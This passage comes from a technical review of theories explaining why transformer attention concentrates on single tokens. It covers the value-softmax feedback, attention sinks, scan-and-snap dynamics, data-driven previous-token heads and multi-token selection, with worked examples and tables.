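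Varre and colleagues also give a sharper estimate, that the losing weights shrink like 1/(log t)² late in training. At that rate, cutting a losing weight to a quarter of its size requires squaring the training time. The leader's projected value grows without limit while the others stay bounded, so one column comes to dominate the value matrix.

### Why the loss and the normalisation matter

Suppose instead that the loss is squared error, half the squared distance between o and b, and that training starts with all values at 0 and slightly unequal logits. The same feedback preserves the order of the keys, but its strength now depends on the remaining error. The output can reach b exactly, and the error shrinks exponentially, so the accumulated gradient is finite and attention generally stops short of one-hot.

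For example, take two keys with initial weights of 0.525 and 0.475 and a target of length 1. By the time the output matches the target, the first weight has risen only to about 0.54. If the target is twice as long, there is more to learn, and the weight rises to about 0.59. In both cases the loss is then 0, so the attention weights stop changing.

Anything that slows the fitting gives the feedback more time to concentrate attention. Varre and colleagues tested this on regression problems where some directions are harder to fit than others, and attention concentrated more as the imbalance grew. The scan-and-snap analysis finds a related effect: attention almost freezes if the output layer learns fast. When Varre and colleagues trained the model to match a target probability distribution, attention again concentrated, but less than in classification. This case may be closer to language modelling,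 where the next word is usually uncertain and the best prediction spreads probability over several candidates.

The feedback also depends on competition between keys. Sigmoid attention applies 1/(1 + exp(−zₖ)) to each key's logit separately, so the weights need not sum to 1. The logit equation then has no −r̄ term, and a key's logit rises whenever its projected value is positive, even if another key's is higher. Several keys can therefore approach full weight together. In simulations with sigmoid and with ReLU (which sets negative logits to 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged), Varre and colleagues did not see the concentration that softmax produces.

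However, normalisation alone does not always produce one-hot weights. If each weight is f(zₖ) divided by the sum of f over all keys, an increasing f preserves the order of the keys, but the strength of the effect depends on the shape of f. Dividing the raw logits by their sum usually fails to produce one-hot weights, but squaring the logits first can work.

### Testing the bias in trained transformers

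Varre and colleagues connect the model to attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a sink as a token that gets a disproportionate share of attention although it carries little information. In language models, the sink is typically the first token (often a beginning-of-sequence marker) or a delimiter such as a full stop. A head that puts nearly all its weight on a sink at every position also has nearly one-hot attention, but it isn't a previous-token head because the key is always the same token.

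The value-softmax model produces sinks if each query position has its own row of logits and all rows share the same values and target. Every row becomes one-hot on the same token, the one whose projected value was highest at the start.

To look for this in a transformer, Varre and colleagues trained two-layer models on an induction task. Each sequence contained random tokens followed by a cue that corresponded to one of them, and the model had to predict the token after the one the cue corresponded to. They used various attention functions and one to eight heads per layer, and excluded runs with an accuracy below 95%. They counted a second-layer head as a sink head if it put more than 90% of its attention on the first token from the random positions, where there was nothing to retrieve. Attention functions with positive, normalised weights consistently produced a higher proportion of sink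 heads than the others.

Whether sinks formed also depended on which predictions the loss included. When it included only the final prediction, and not those at the random positions, almost no sinks formed under any attention function, and the heads tended to duplicate one another. So softmax alone did not produce sinks. They appeared when the loss rewarded constant predictions at positions where induction was useless.

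In a second experiment, Varre and colleagues split the vocabulary into four groups, one for each label, and drew all the tokens in a sequence from the same group. Any one token reveals the label, so every attention pattern can solve the task. They then took two sequences with different labels, swapped their most-attended tokens and checked whether the predictions flipped. With one layer and one head, a single swap easily reversed the softmax model's prediction, although all the other tokens still came from the original label's group. The effect faded as they added heads and layers, because different heads concentrated on different tokens.

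This is the clearest evidence for the bias, since the task gives no reason to prefer one token, but it is still indirect. A flip shows that one token dominates the prediction, which could also happen if that token had an unusually large value. The reported rate is also the highest over all heads and layers. The fading suggests that individual heads can be sharp while the network as a whole uses many tokens.

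The third experiment uses two language models with 7 billion parameters from *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (2024), one with softmax and one with unnormalised sigmoid attention. Their training losses matched, and their average benchmark scores were 59.0 for softmax and 59.6 for sigmoid. Varre and colleagues ran both on 1,000 text samples of up to 256 tokens and computed, for each head, the average share of attention on the most-attended token. The softmax heads were significantly sharper. Softmax thus changes how a large model distributes its attention without clearly improving its performance. But the measure covers all sharp heads, including sinks and previous-token heads, so it doesn't show which kinds softmax sharpened.

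In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison in models they trained. They counted the heads that put more than 30% of their attention, on average, on the first of 64 tokens. For attention without normalisation, they divided the weights by their sum before counting.

| Model size | Attention | Heads with a sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
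| about 60 million parameters | softmax | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| about 60 million parameters | sigmoid, not normalised | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| about 60 million parameters | sigmoid, normalised | 30.24% | 3.74 |
| 1 billion parameters | softmax | 45.11% | 3.07 |
| 1 billion parameters | sigmoid, not normalised | 2.46% | 3.10 |

The normalised sigmoid is the most informative row. It applies the same function to each key as the row above it but restores the normalisation, and the sinks return. This fits the value-softmax model, in which more attention to one key leaves less for the others, but it also fits an explanation that doesn't involve implicit bias.

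### Sinks as a way to do nothing

Softmax attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to contribute at some position can't set them all to zero. It can, however, attend to a token whose value vector is close to zero. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require this.

In the task he studies, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a trigger token, and zero at every other position. The average includes the trigger but not the first token, which only marks the beginning. The ordinary tokens need nonzero values so that their content appears in the average. If the head attended to them at a non-trigger position, that content would enter an output that should be zero. As the worst-case error of a one-layer softmax model approaches zero, its attention on the first token must therefore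 approach 1 at every non-trigger position, with probability as close to 1 as desired. With several layers, the theorem guarantees a sink only in at least one layer and at some position. ReLU attention can solve the task exactly with no attention on the first token, because all its weights at a position can be zero.

The theorem holds for any training method. Sinks arise in this task because of what softmax can express, whereas in the value-softmax model uniform attention would work just as well. Under both accounts, sinks should disappear without normalisation, so neither the 7-billion-parameter comparison nor the table above distinguishes them.

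The values can help distinguish the two. In the value-softmax model, the winning key has the largest projected value, which grows without limit. Gu and colleagues found the reverse in LLaMA3-8B, where the first token's values were much smaller than those of other tokens. They also gave every head in their small model an extra key whose value was fixed at zero. A sink formed on this key in 73.34% of heads and on the first token in none, and the validation loss was practically the same. A key with a value of zero could not win the feedback race, because its projected value would stay at zero while the others grew, so these sinks look like places to put unused attention.

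This is stronger evidence against the model as a general theory of sinks than against its relevance to previous-token heads. A previous-token head uses the content of the token it attends to, so that token's value vector can't be negligible. The feedback between values and attention is therefore more plausible in a previous-token head than in a head that is doing nothing.

### From one winner to a constant offset

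Even so, the theorem does not predict a previous-token head. It predicts that attention concentrates on the key with the highest projected value at initialization. With shared values and a shared target, that is the same key for every row of logits, so the attention matrix shows a vertical stripe rather than the diagonal of a previous-token head. The model treats the logits as free parameters, so no parameter connects the choices made at different positions, whereas a real head computes all its logits from the same query and key matrices.

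Initialisation probably doesn't fully explain where attention goes in trained models, either. Gu and colleagues moved the sink by changing the training data. When they replaced the first two tokens of every training sequence with random ones, 14.08% of heads had a sink on the second token and only 1.98% on the first. When they always put the same token in the second or third position, the sink formed on that token.

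The proof also relies on a single fixed target. Every gradient on the output points along b, so training reduces to one projected value and one logit per key. In a language model, the useful direction changes with the context, and a value that helps one prediction may harm another. Varre and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but attention also concentrated in their unbalanced regression problems, where the gradient does not stay aligned with the target.

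In their induction experiment, nearly all the first-layer heads attended to the previous token, so they left that layer out of their count of sink heads. They did not report how sharp the previous-token heads were. The task requires information about the previous token, which can explain why the heads attended to offset 1, but feedback could still have sharpened them afterwards. As a head attends more to the previous token, its value matrix and the later layers receive more training on that token's content, which could make attending to it more useful. This would be a natural extension of the theorem, but the proof does not cover it.

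## The view that attention narrows and then almost stops ("scan and snap")

In the previous section's value-softmax model, all attention eventually moves to one key, even if slowly. Tian and colleagues study a one-layer language model in which attention also narrows (the "scan") but then changes so slowly that it looks frozen while several words still share it (the "snap"). Their model has no positional encoding, so it cannot contain a previous-token head, but a similar slowdown might leave such a head well short of one-hot after training.

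### The model and its assumptions

The model reads a sequence and predicts the next token. The last token provides the query, and the head attends to the tokens before it. Training adjusts two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. In the table Z, the entry zₘₗ is the attention logit for query token m and key token l. The table Y is the decoder, and its entries set how strongly attention on one token favours another as the next token. Every entry in both tables is a free parameter, whereas a real transformer computes them from shared embeddings and smaller matrices. Y and Z start at 0 and have separate learning rates, η_Y and η_Z.

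Suppose the last token is always "bank" and the next token is either "account" or "erosion". Before "account", the earlier tokens are "the" (40%), "deposit" (40%) and "loan" (20%). Before "erosion", they are "the" (40%), "river" (40%) and "water" (20%). "The" is a common token because it occurs with more than one next token. The other four are distinct tokens because each occurs with only one next token.

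The analysis makes four main assumptions:

- The model has no positional encoding, so every copy of a word gets the same logit.
- Sequences are so long that each word's share of the sequence equals its probability.
- The decoder learns much faster than attention, so the analysis can solve for Y as if attention stood still.
- The next token determines the last one. "Account" can follow only "bank", although "bank" can precede both "account" and "erosion". Real text breaks this rule constantly, since "account" also follows "savings" and "user".

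Let P(l|n) be the probability of word l when n comes next. The total attention on word l is then

cₗ = P(l|n) exp(zₘₗ) / Σⱼ P(j|n) exp(zₘⱼ)

This total covers all copies of the word. Even if it reached 1, the head would spread its attention evenly over every place where the word occurs. One-hot attention in this model therefore means attention to one word rather than one position.

Before decoding, the model rescales the list of totals to a vector f of length 1, much as many transformers normalise a layer's output. In the example, the vector for "account" starts with entries of 2/3 for "the", 2/3 for "deposit" and 1/3 for "loan".

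### Which words gain attention

For a distinct token l, the logit grows at the rate

dzₘₗ/dt = η_Z ξ fₗ²

Here ξ is a positive number that is the same for all the distinct tokens of a given next token. It depends on how much the decoder has learned and how much the vectors for different next tokens overlap. One factor of fₗ comes from the attention weight in the general formula for the push on a logit. The other arises because the fast decoder has learned most about the tokens that already get the most attention. This feedback is like the one between values and logits in the previous section.

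If the data contain only one common token, its logit falls. In the example, "deposit" starts out gaining four times as fast as "loan", and "the" falls two and a half times as fast as "deposit" rises. Solving the equations for this case gives the following attention when "account" comes next:

| Rise in the logit of "deposit" | "the" | "deposit" | "loan" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
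| 0.5 | 12% | 66% | 22% |
| 1 | 3% | 80% | 17% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 93% | 7% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 97% | 3% |

The common word "the" loses most of its attention early. "Loan" gains a little during that drop, then loses attention to "deposit", although the logit for "loan" never falls.

Tian and colleagues describe this competition with an exact formula. For two distinct tokens l and l′ of the same next token, they define the relative gain as r = (fₗ/fₗ′)² − 1 and prove that

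r(t) = r(0) · exp(2(zₘₗ(t) − zₘₗ(0)))

The exponential is the growth factor of token l. "Deposit" is twice as frequent as "loan", so r(0) = 2² − 1 = 3. Once the logit of "deposit" has risen by 1, the growth factor is e² ≈ 7.4 and r is about 22.2. "Deposit" then has √(22.2 + 1) ≈ 4.8 times the attention of "loan".

Rare words lose attention earlier than frequent ones. If "loan" had a probability of 36% instead of 20%, the same rise of 1 would give "deposit" only 1.65 times as much attention as "loan". Two equally frequent words with equal starting logits would always receive equal attention, because r(0) would be 0.

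Starting logits can also change which word a head favours. If two words have probabilities of 40% and 36%, the head will favour the rarer word when that word's random starting logit is more than 0.105 higher than the other's. Tian and colleagues suggest that this is one use of having several heads, since each starts from different logits and may settle on a different combination of words.

Either "deposit" or "loan" identifies "account" with certainty, so the task does not require the head to choose between them. But the rescaling to length 1 rewards narrowing, so the narrowing isn't a pure implicit bias. Suppose "the" keeps 20% of the attention in both classes. If one distinct word gets the other 80%, the vectors for "account" and "erosion" have a dot product of 0.06. If two words get 40% each, the dot product is 0.11, which makes the classes harder to tell apart. Concentration therefore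 lowers the loss as long as a common word still has some attention. When "the" has none, the vectors don't overlap at all, and the gradient no longer favours one distinct word over another.

### Why the narrowing slows

One of the two reasons the push on attention fades is that the overlap between classes shrinks. In the example, the overlap falls from 0.44 to 0.0015 by the time the logit of "deposit" has risen by 1, and ξ varies roughly with the square of the overlap.

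The other reason is that the decoder fits the data. Attention receives its gradient through the decoder, and the strength of that gradient is close to G(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. G is the output gap, the amount by which the decoder's output for that token exceeds its output for any other. At the start G is 0, so attention doesn't change. The gradient grows as the decoder learns, then shrinks toward 0 as p approaches 1.

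With K possible next tokens and a vocabulary of M, the output gap after t steps satisfies

exp(G) + (M − 1)G = 1 + Mη_Y t/K

Early on, G grows linearly, as η_Y t/K. Later it grows only like ln(Mη_Y t/K), the same logarithmic growth as in logistic regression. The early formula holds up to step K ln M/η_Y, and the late one holds from about twice that step. With 10 next tokens, 1,000 words and a decoder rate of 0.5, these are steps 138 and 276 if one ignores lower-order terms. Including those terms moves the second boundary to about step 365.

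| Step | Output gap G | Probability on wrong tokens | Strength of the gradient on attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 99.8% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 88% | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 10.6 | 2.5% | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 13.1 | 0.2% | 0.027 |
| 100,000 | 15.4 | 0.02% | 0.003 |

Tian and colleagues combine the two effects in an estimate of the leading word's growth factor. It grows like a power of t, at most linearly, in the early stage and at most like ln t in the late stage. Their formula also implies that the growth factor increases by no more than G does between any two moments. That allows an almost tenfold increase from step 10 to step 100, but only a factor of 1.7 from step 1,000 to step 1,000,000. A leading word with 4.8 times its rival's attention at step 1,000 would therefore have at most 6.2 times its rival's attention at step 1,000,000.

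The slowdown to logarithmic growth depends on the common word losing its attention, which also removes the overlap between classes. If the overlap stayed constant, the growth factor would still increase faster than any power of t, even late in training and despite the fading gradient.

In the formula, ln t grows slowly but has no upper limit, so the leading word's advantage over every other word grows without bound, and in infinite time it receives all the attention. The paper's claim that attention "will not collapse to one-hot" is thus a claim about speed. Tian and colleagues wrote that the process "stops" in the abstract they submitted for review, but changed this in the later version to "decelerates", which the mathematics supports.

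The two learning rates affect how sharp attention is when it slows. Once the growth factor is large, its upper limit is roughly proportional to √(η_Z/η_Y) · G. Quadrupling the decoder's rate while keeping attention's rate fixed halves the square root and, late in training, adds only about 1.4 to G. The decoder finishes sooner, and attention stays more spread out. Raising both rates by the same factor leaves the square root unchanged and increases G a little, so attention becomes slightly sharper.

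### Which steps are proved

Under the stated assumptions, Tian and colleagues prove that distinct tokens gain, that a single common token loses, and that the relative-gain formula is exact. For several common tokens, their proof that all of them lose covers only a symmetric case with one query token, matching distinct tokens in every class, and common tokens that are equally frequent everywhere. They also prove that the gradient through the decoder rises and then falls, but for a slightly modified update of Y.

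The slowdown is less well supported. Its logarithmic rate follows exactly from a simplified equation for one common token, but that equation is an estimate that treats the normalisation of attention as constant and the common token's share as already small. In the "bank" example, the normalisation doesn't stay constant. The growing weight on "deposit" makes the overlap shrink faster than the estimate assumes, so the true slowdown is probably more severe.

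The theorems also require the overlap between classes to stay within a range. Strictly, the eigenvalues of the overlap matrix must have absolute values of at least 6/√M and below 1/K. For a vocabulary of 50,000, the lower bound is 0.027, and the two-class example falls below it before the logit of "deposit" has risen by 1. As common tokens lose attention, the model therefore eventually stops meeting the theorems' conditions, so their guarantees do not extend to infinite time. Tian and colleagues use 10 classes and 1,000 words for their numerical simulation, which makes the lower bound (0.19) higher than the upper one (0.1). The table above therefore shows how the formulas behave at that size, but the theorems do not cover that case.

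### Synthetic data, Adam and WikiText

The smallest experiment uses two next tokens and a vocabulary of 30 words, of which 10 are common to both next tokens and 10 are distinct to each. Tian and colleagues trained Y and Z directly by stochastic gradient descent with momentum, on sequences of 128 tokens. With both learning rates at 1, attention became sparse and concentrated on the most frequent distinct words, as the relative-gain formula predicts. Raising the decoder's learning rate to 10 made training converge faster but left attention less sparse.

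Tian and colleagues tested the prediction about learning rates on a larger synthetic data set by measuring the entropy of attention over the distinct words, which is higher when attention is more spread out. Entropy fell as attention's learning rate rose. The predicted increase with the decoder's learning rate appeared only when that rate was more than about twice attention's. They attribute this threshold to the assumption of a fast decoder, which fails when the two rates are similar.

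Replacing gradient descent with Adam changed the result. On the small data set, both tables used the same learning rate, and attention settled on a different subset of distinct words at each of the rates tried (0.1, 0.5 and 1). So the frequency rule may not predict which words keep the attention under Adam, the optimiser that most transformers use. The paper leaves the analysis of Adam to future work.

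Tian and colleagues trained one-layer and three-layer transformers on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using the ordinary embeddings and matrices. Attention in the lowest layer became sparse and then appeared to freeze, although the learning rate stayed constant. In one-layer models, a higher learning rate led to lower average entropy on held-out text. These results agree with the theory but don't test its most specific prediction. An ordinary transformer has no separate tables Y and Z, and the researchers note that it is unclear how to set the two learning rates there. One would also expect attention to stop narrowing early in any model whose loss has mostly stopped falling.

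### Could a positional bias be added?

Tian and colleagues remark that positional encoding "can be added easily" as a bias on the logits. Some transformers use such biases, including ALiBi, which lowers a key's logit in proportion to its distance from the query. Adding a bias b to a logit multiplies the key's unnormalised weight by exp(b), so the bias acts like a prior that favours some keys before the head has learned anything about their content.

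This is algebraically correct for a bias fixed in advance, but it is less useful for explaining a previous-token head. A positional bias depends on a place in the sequence, whereas the entry zₘₗ belongs to a word. In this model the words before the query come in random order, so a given word is equally likely at every offset. A mild bias, spread over many positions, therefore cancels out of the totals cₗ. A strong bias towards the previous token leaves the head with one randomly drawn word, which contradicts the assumption of long sequences. In the "bank" example that word would be "the" 40% of the time, and in those cases the head would have no information about what comes next.

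Training would not create such a bias from nothing either. If the biases for all offsets started at zero and were trainable, each would receive the same average gradient, because no offset is more informative than another. That average would be zero, because the gradients on the logits of one query sum to zero. A prior can describe a head that already favors offset 1, but training would produce that preference only on data in which order matters.

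### Attention that settles in a model with positions

A later analysis does include positions. In *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition*, Huang, Liang and Yang (2025) train one attention layer and one linear output layer on strings of the letters a and b. Every combination of letter and position has its own embedding, at right angles to all the others. In the "even pairs" task, the model must decide whether "ab" and "ba" occur an even number of times in total, which is equivalent to checking whether the first and last letters are the same. For example, "aabba" contains one "ab" and one "ba", and begins and ends with a.

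In the first of two training phases, both layers grow quickly. The token score of the first position rises, partly because strings of length 1 always have a positive label, and the scores of later positions fall. The head comes to favour the first letter if it matches the last, and the second letter if it doesn't. In the second phase, the attention parameters stay within a constant distance of where they were, while the norm of the output layer grows at least as fast as log t and its direction approaches a max-margin separator. So attention settles while the output layer keeps growing, as in scan and snap.

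The causes differ, however. Huang and colleagues cut the attention layer's learning rate by a factor λ when the first phase ends, and they also divide all attention logits by λ. Their theorem requires λ to be at least on the order of the squared maximum string length. Attention therefore settles largely because of the training schedule, which they defend as an approximation to a decaying learning rate or to Adam. In scan and snap, both learning rates are constant, and the slowdown comes from the training dynamics. Huang and colleagues' result also holds only up to a finite number of steps, so it doesn't establish whether attention would keep sharpening afterwards.

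Their theorem doesn't show that the settled attention is sharp, either. In a string of length L, it guarantees only that the favoured letter gets more than an even share, 1/L, of the attention. The output layer can then separate the classes by growing, without further change in the attention. In their experiments, on strings of up to six letters, the loss fell quickly. The first phase ended at step 100, but the output layer's slow logarithmic growth didn't begin until around step 600. These runs used λ = 2, far below the squared maximum length of 36.

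In a second task, parity check, the model works out step by step whether a string contains an even number of b's, adding each intermediate answer to the end of the string. At each step it must compare the last letter with the letter a fixed number of places back (three if the original string has four letters). The labels make this offset useful, and the attention logits for that position come to differ most from the others. The attention given to that position depends on whether the two letters match, so this isn't a fixed-offset head in the usual sense. Because the embeddings of different positions have nothing in common, the model has to learn the comparison separately for each length.

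## The view that the data make the head attend to the previous token

In the scan-and-snap model, no offset helps more than another, but Nichani and colleagues study sequences in which each token depends on the token at one particular earlier position. They prove that the first attention layer learns to put almost all its attention on that position. On this view, a previous-token head attends to offset 1 because each token in the data depends on the one before it, and is sharp because only one position matters.

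### Sequences with a hidden parent for each position

A hidden graph assigns each position i at most one parent, an earlier position p(i). The graph is the same for every training sequence, but each sequence has its own table π of transition probabilities, where π(s′|s) is the probability that a token is s′ if its parent is s. Tokens without a parent follow the long-run distribution of π. The last token is random, and the model has to predict which token would follow it under π.

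If each position's parent is the position just before it, the sequence is a Markov chain. Suppose the last letter is "a". Since π is new in every sequence, the model can't have memorised what follows "a". It has to find the letters that came just after each earlier "a" and count them, which a previous-token head and an induction head can do together. In another graph, the positions form pairs, and each even position depends on the odd position before it, so the model needs to look one token back only from the even positions.

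The network has two attention layers with one head each. Nichani and colleagues first trained all its weights by gradient descent for about 131,000 steps. Only three blocks of weights grew large, and one of them, the table of first-layer logits between positions, took the shape of the hidden graph. The proof covers a reduced network with only these three blocks, in which the output block stays fixed and the other two train:

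- The table A has an entry Aᵢⱼ for every pair of positions. This is the first layer's attention logit for a query at position i and a key at position j, and it doesn't depend on which tokens are there.
- The table B compares the last token with the tokens that the first layer has copied to each position. It starts as a small number β₀ times the identity matrix, so the second layer already slightly prefers positions with a matching copy.

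Training has two stages. Stage 1 trains A from zero while B stays frozen, and stage 2 trains B while A stays frozen. Both stages use the exact average loss over all possible sequences rather than over a finite sample.

### How the gradient finds the parent

In stage 1, the push on Aᵢⱼ is proportional to aᵢⱼ(gᵢⱼ − ḡᵢ), apart from an error that shrinks as sequences get longer. This is the general formula for the push on a logit, with a token score that depends only on the data:

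gᵢⱼ = E[ Σ (π(s′|s) / μ(s′)) · P(sⱼ = s, sᵢ = s′) ] − 1

The sum runs over all pairs of tokens s and s′, μ is the long-run distribution of π, and E averages over the possible tables π. The ratio π(s′|s)/μ(s′) is above 1 when a parent s makes s′ more likely than usual. Position j therefore scores highly if its token and the token at i tend to look like a parent and its child.

For the true parent, this score equals the χ² mutual information between sᵢ and its parent, a measure of dependence that is 0 for independent tokens. For any other earlier position, the score is at most the average of two dependences on sᵢ, the parent's and that position's. That position's token is connected to sᵢ only through the parent, and dependence can't grow along such a chain (the data processing inequality). Under the paper's assumptions, dependence strictly decreases, so the parent scores higher than every other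 earlier position.

In one example, a two-letter Markov chain generates each sequence. Each letter repeats the previous one with probability 0.9 in half the sequences and 0.1 in the other half. Two letters k steps apart then have a dependence of 0.8²ᵏ.

| Letter the head could attend to | Dependence on the current letter | Score | Score if all sequences are of the repeating kind |
|---|---|---|---|
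| current letter | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| one back | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| two back | 0.41 | 0 | 0.51 |
| three back | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| four back | 0.17 | 0 | 0.33 |

The previous letter has the highest score. The letter two back scores 0 because it usually equals the current letter in both kinds of sequence, whereas a parent usually equals the current letter in a repeating sequence and differs from it in an alternating one, so the contributions from the two kinds cancel. If the head starts with even attention on these five letters, the first step raises the logit of the previous letter by 0.086 and that of the letter three back by 0.040, and lowers each of the others by 0.042, all multiplied by the same small constant.

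The last column shows that dependence on the parent is not enough to make the head attend to the previous token. If letters repeat in every sequence, the current letter has the highest score, and the head would at first learn to attend to its own position. This lowers the loss because the current letter is then a good guess for the next one. The theorem's assumptions rule this case out by requiring every transition to have the same average probability across sequences, which makes the current token's score exactly 0.

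### From the highest score to sharp attention

The scores stay practically constant throughout stage 1, because they depend on the data and the second layer doesn't change. As in the earlier example of four keys with fixed scores, the best key's logit therefore keeps pulling ahead. Nichani and colleagues prove that for long enough sequences and suitable step sizes and training times, every position with a parent ends up giving that parent a weight of at least 1 − O(1/T), where T is the sequence length. If the constant in this bound is 1 and T is 1,000, then for a query near the end of the sequence, the parent's logit must exceed a typical competitor's by about 13.8.

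Attention stays nearly even at positions without a parent, since all their scores are 0. So the same head can be almost one-hot at some positions and fully spread out at others, even though the softmax and the training procedure are the same. This is the best evidence in the paper that the data control sharpness. It also distinguishes this account from the value-softmax model, where attention becomes one-hot even if every key would work equally well.

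In stage 2, B grows to about log T times the identity matrix in the Markov case, and the loss approaches the lowest possible value as sequences get longer. So the proof shows that the first layer is sharp after a finite number of steps, and it doesn't depend on a single huge step.

But the theorem doesn't show that the task needs such a sharp head. Suppose the first layer puts 0.8 of its attention on the previous letter and spreads the other 0.2 evenly over a long sequence, and let β be the size of the entries on B's diagonal. The evenly spread part adds nearly the same amount to every copy, so the second layer's logit gap between a position with a matching predecessor and one without is 0.8β instead of β. Raising β by a quarter makes up the difference, so sharpening the first layer would hardly reduce the loss.

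Stage 1 prevents this kind of compensation because it keeps β fixed at a small value. Training can then lower the loss only by sharpening the first layer's attention, and the gradient toward sharper attention doesn't fade as it would if the second layer were learning too. The data determine which position the head attends to, but the near-one-hot attention also depends on the training schedule.

### Storing a link from each position to the one before

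Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, obtain a previous-token head by a different method. They generated sequences of characters with the letter-pair statistics of Shakespeare's text, except after a few trigger characters. Within a sequence, each trigger is always followed by the same output character, which changes from one sequence to the next. For example, "t" might always be followed by "k" in one sequence and by "e" in another. From a trigger's second occurrence onward, a two-layer transformer predicted the output character with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in all sequences, and 95% when they varied. A one-layer model's accuracy was around 55%.

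Their analysis treats each weight matrix as an associative memory. Every position t has a fixed random vector pₜ, and in high dimensions these vectors are nearly at right angles to one another and have length close to 1. The first layer can then store the previous-token pattern as a sum of products:

W = Σₜ pₜ pₜ₋₁ᵀ

For a query at position t and a key at position s, the logit pₜᵀ W pₛ is close to 1 if s = t − 1 and close to 0 otherwise.

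Three gradient steps, each on a different matrix, produce this pattern. All three matrices start at zero in the calculation.

1. The first step trains the second layer's output matrix. Attention is still even, so the network sees only which characters occur and how often. The correct output character always occurs somewhere in the context, which is enough for the matrix to learn to turn each attended character into a prediction of that character.
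2. The second step trains the second layer's attention. Each position already contains an even average of the characters up to that point, and this includes a trace of the trigger if the trigger has occurred. The step links a trigger in the query to this trace in the keys.
3. The third step trains the first layer's attention. The loss now falls if the trace of the trigger becomes stronger at the position that holds the correct output character. That character comes right after the trigger, so the query at position t gains a link to position t − 1.

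Other positions may also contain the right character, but only by chance, and with a large vocabulary this is rare. Up to that error, the third step makes the logit for position t − 1 exceed every other logit by

η · c · P(trigger at t − 1) / t

where η is the step size and c is a constant that depends on the two earlier steps and the sequence length. The formula explains the offset, but sharpness depends on η. Bietti and colleagues note that a large enough step saturates the softmax. They do not show that a sequence of ordinary steps would continue towards one-hot attention.

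The division by t also makes the head less sharp at later positions. Suppose a trigger is equally likely to occur just before position 10 and just before position 100, and the step is large enough to give the previous token 90% of the attention at position 10, which takes a logit gap of about 4.4. The gap at position 100 is then only 0.44, and with 99 competitors the previous token gets 1.5% of the attention. A single step would therefore have to be enormous to make the head equally sharp everywhere.

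In the experiments, which used ordinary training with many small steps, the first layer also learned the correct links much faster for the first 64 positions than for later ones. Bietti and colleagues suggest that attending to the first occurrence of each trigger is enough for the task, and that this occurrence tends to come early. Their measure counts only how often a position's strongest link goes to the position before it, so even a perfect score would be compatible with quite diffuse attention.

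The third step simplifies the problem by assuming that each sequence has one trigger, that the characters are uniformly random, and that the loss counts only the prediction after the trigger's second occurrence. It also replaces the second layer's softmax with a linear approximation and lets the first layer compare only positions, not characters. The vocabulary must be much larger than the sequence length, so that chance matches stay rare. Nichani and colleagues assume the opposite, that the sequence length is much larger than the vocabulary. Since both proofs arrive at the same offset, neither condition seems essential to it.

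### A logit gap from one positional step

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) includes a calculation that shows even more directly how the step size sets the sharpness. Each sequence consists of two subjects, each followed by its attribute, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". A one-layer model has to predict "Tokyo" from the first three words. The value matrix already encodes the facts, so attending to "France" or "Japan" raises the logit for that country's capital by β. Attention depends only on position and starts out uniform.

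With even attention, the model gives "Paris" and "Tokyo" nearly equal probability. Attending more to "France" would strengthen the wrong answer, so its token score is about −β/2. The score of "Japan" is at least about β/2, and that of "Paris" is close to 0. After one gradient step of size η, the differences between the words' attention logits are η/3 times the differences between their scores, because each word has a third of the attention. The logit of "Japan" is then about ηβ/6 above that of "Paris" and ηβ/3 above that of "France".

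| Step size times β | Gap between "Japan" and "Paris" | Attention on "Japan" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 18 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.99995 |

The step has the same direction in every row. A small step produces a slight preference for the third position, and a very large one produces nearly one-hot attention. So the calculation shows that the data can create a positional preference where there was none, but not how sharp the trained head will be.

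The head learns offset 0, not the previous position, because "Japan" is the current token when the model predicts "Tokyo". This makes sense, since the first pair is irrelevant if all the statements are true. Ravfogel and colleagues also trained models on data in which some sequences had random attributes in both pairs. The first pair then helps to predict whether the second will be true, and in one-layer models the third token attended to both earlier words. The one-step calculation covers only true sequences, but the contrast fits the view that heads learn to attend to wherever the useful information is in the data.

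### When the answer needs several tokens

If the data determine how many keys a head selects, a head trained on a task that needs several tokens should attend to several positions. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) prove a result of this kind in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot*. Each input has T random vectors and a query that specifies q of their positions, where q is at least 2 and less than T/4. The target is the average of the vectors at those positions. For example, if q = 3 and the query specifies positions 4, 17 and 90, the model should output (x₄ + x₁₇ + x₉₀)/3.

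In the simplest version, each position has a one-hot code, a vector with a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else, and the query is the sum of the codes of the named positions. A one-layer transformer trains its value matrix and its merged query-key matrix together, from zero and with the same learning rate. The symmetry of the task reduces all this to two numbers. One is the scale α of the values, and the other is the logit gap C between named and unnamed positions. Each named position gets the weight

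1 / (q + (T − q) exp(−C))

Wang and colleagues prove that the loss approaches 0, which requires this weight to approach 1/q. The table shows the attention for T = 200 and q = 3, the sizes they used in their main experiments.

| Logit gap C | Weight on each named position | Total weight on the other 197 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.985 |
| 4 | 0.151 | 0.546 |
| 8 | 0.326 | 0.022 |
| 12 | 0.333 | 0.0004 |

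The head becomes sharp in one sense, because C grows without bound and the unnamed positions lose all their attention in the limit. But the logits of the three named positions stay equal, so the head attends to them equally. Softmax can therefore select several keys even when values and attention train together.

One-hot attention would do badly here. If the model outputs only one of the three named vectors, the expected squared error is 2/3 per coordinate, twice the error from always outputting zero. Shrinking the output to a third of its size reduces the error to 2/9, but attending equally to the three positions, with full-size values, reduces it to 0.

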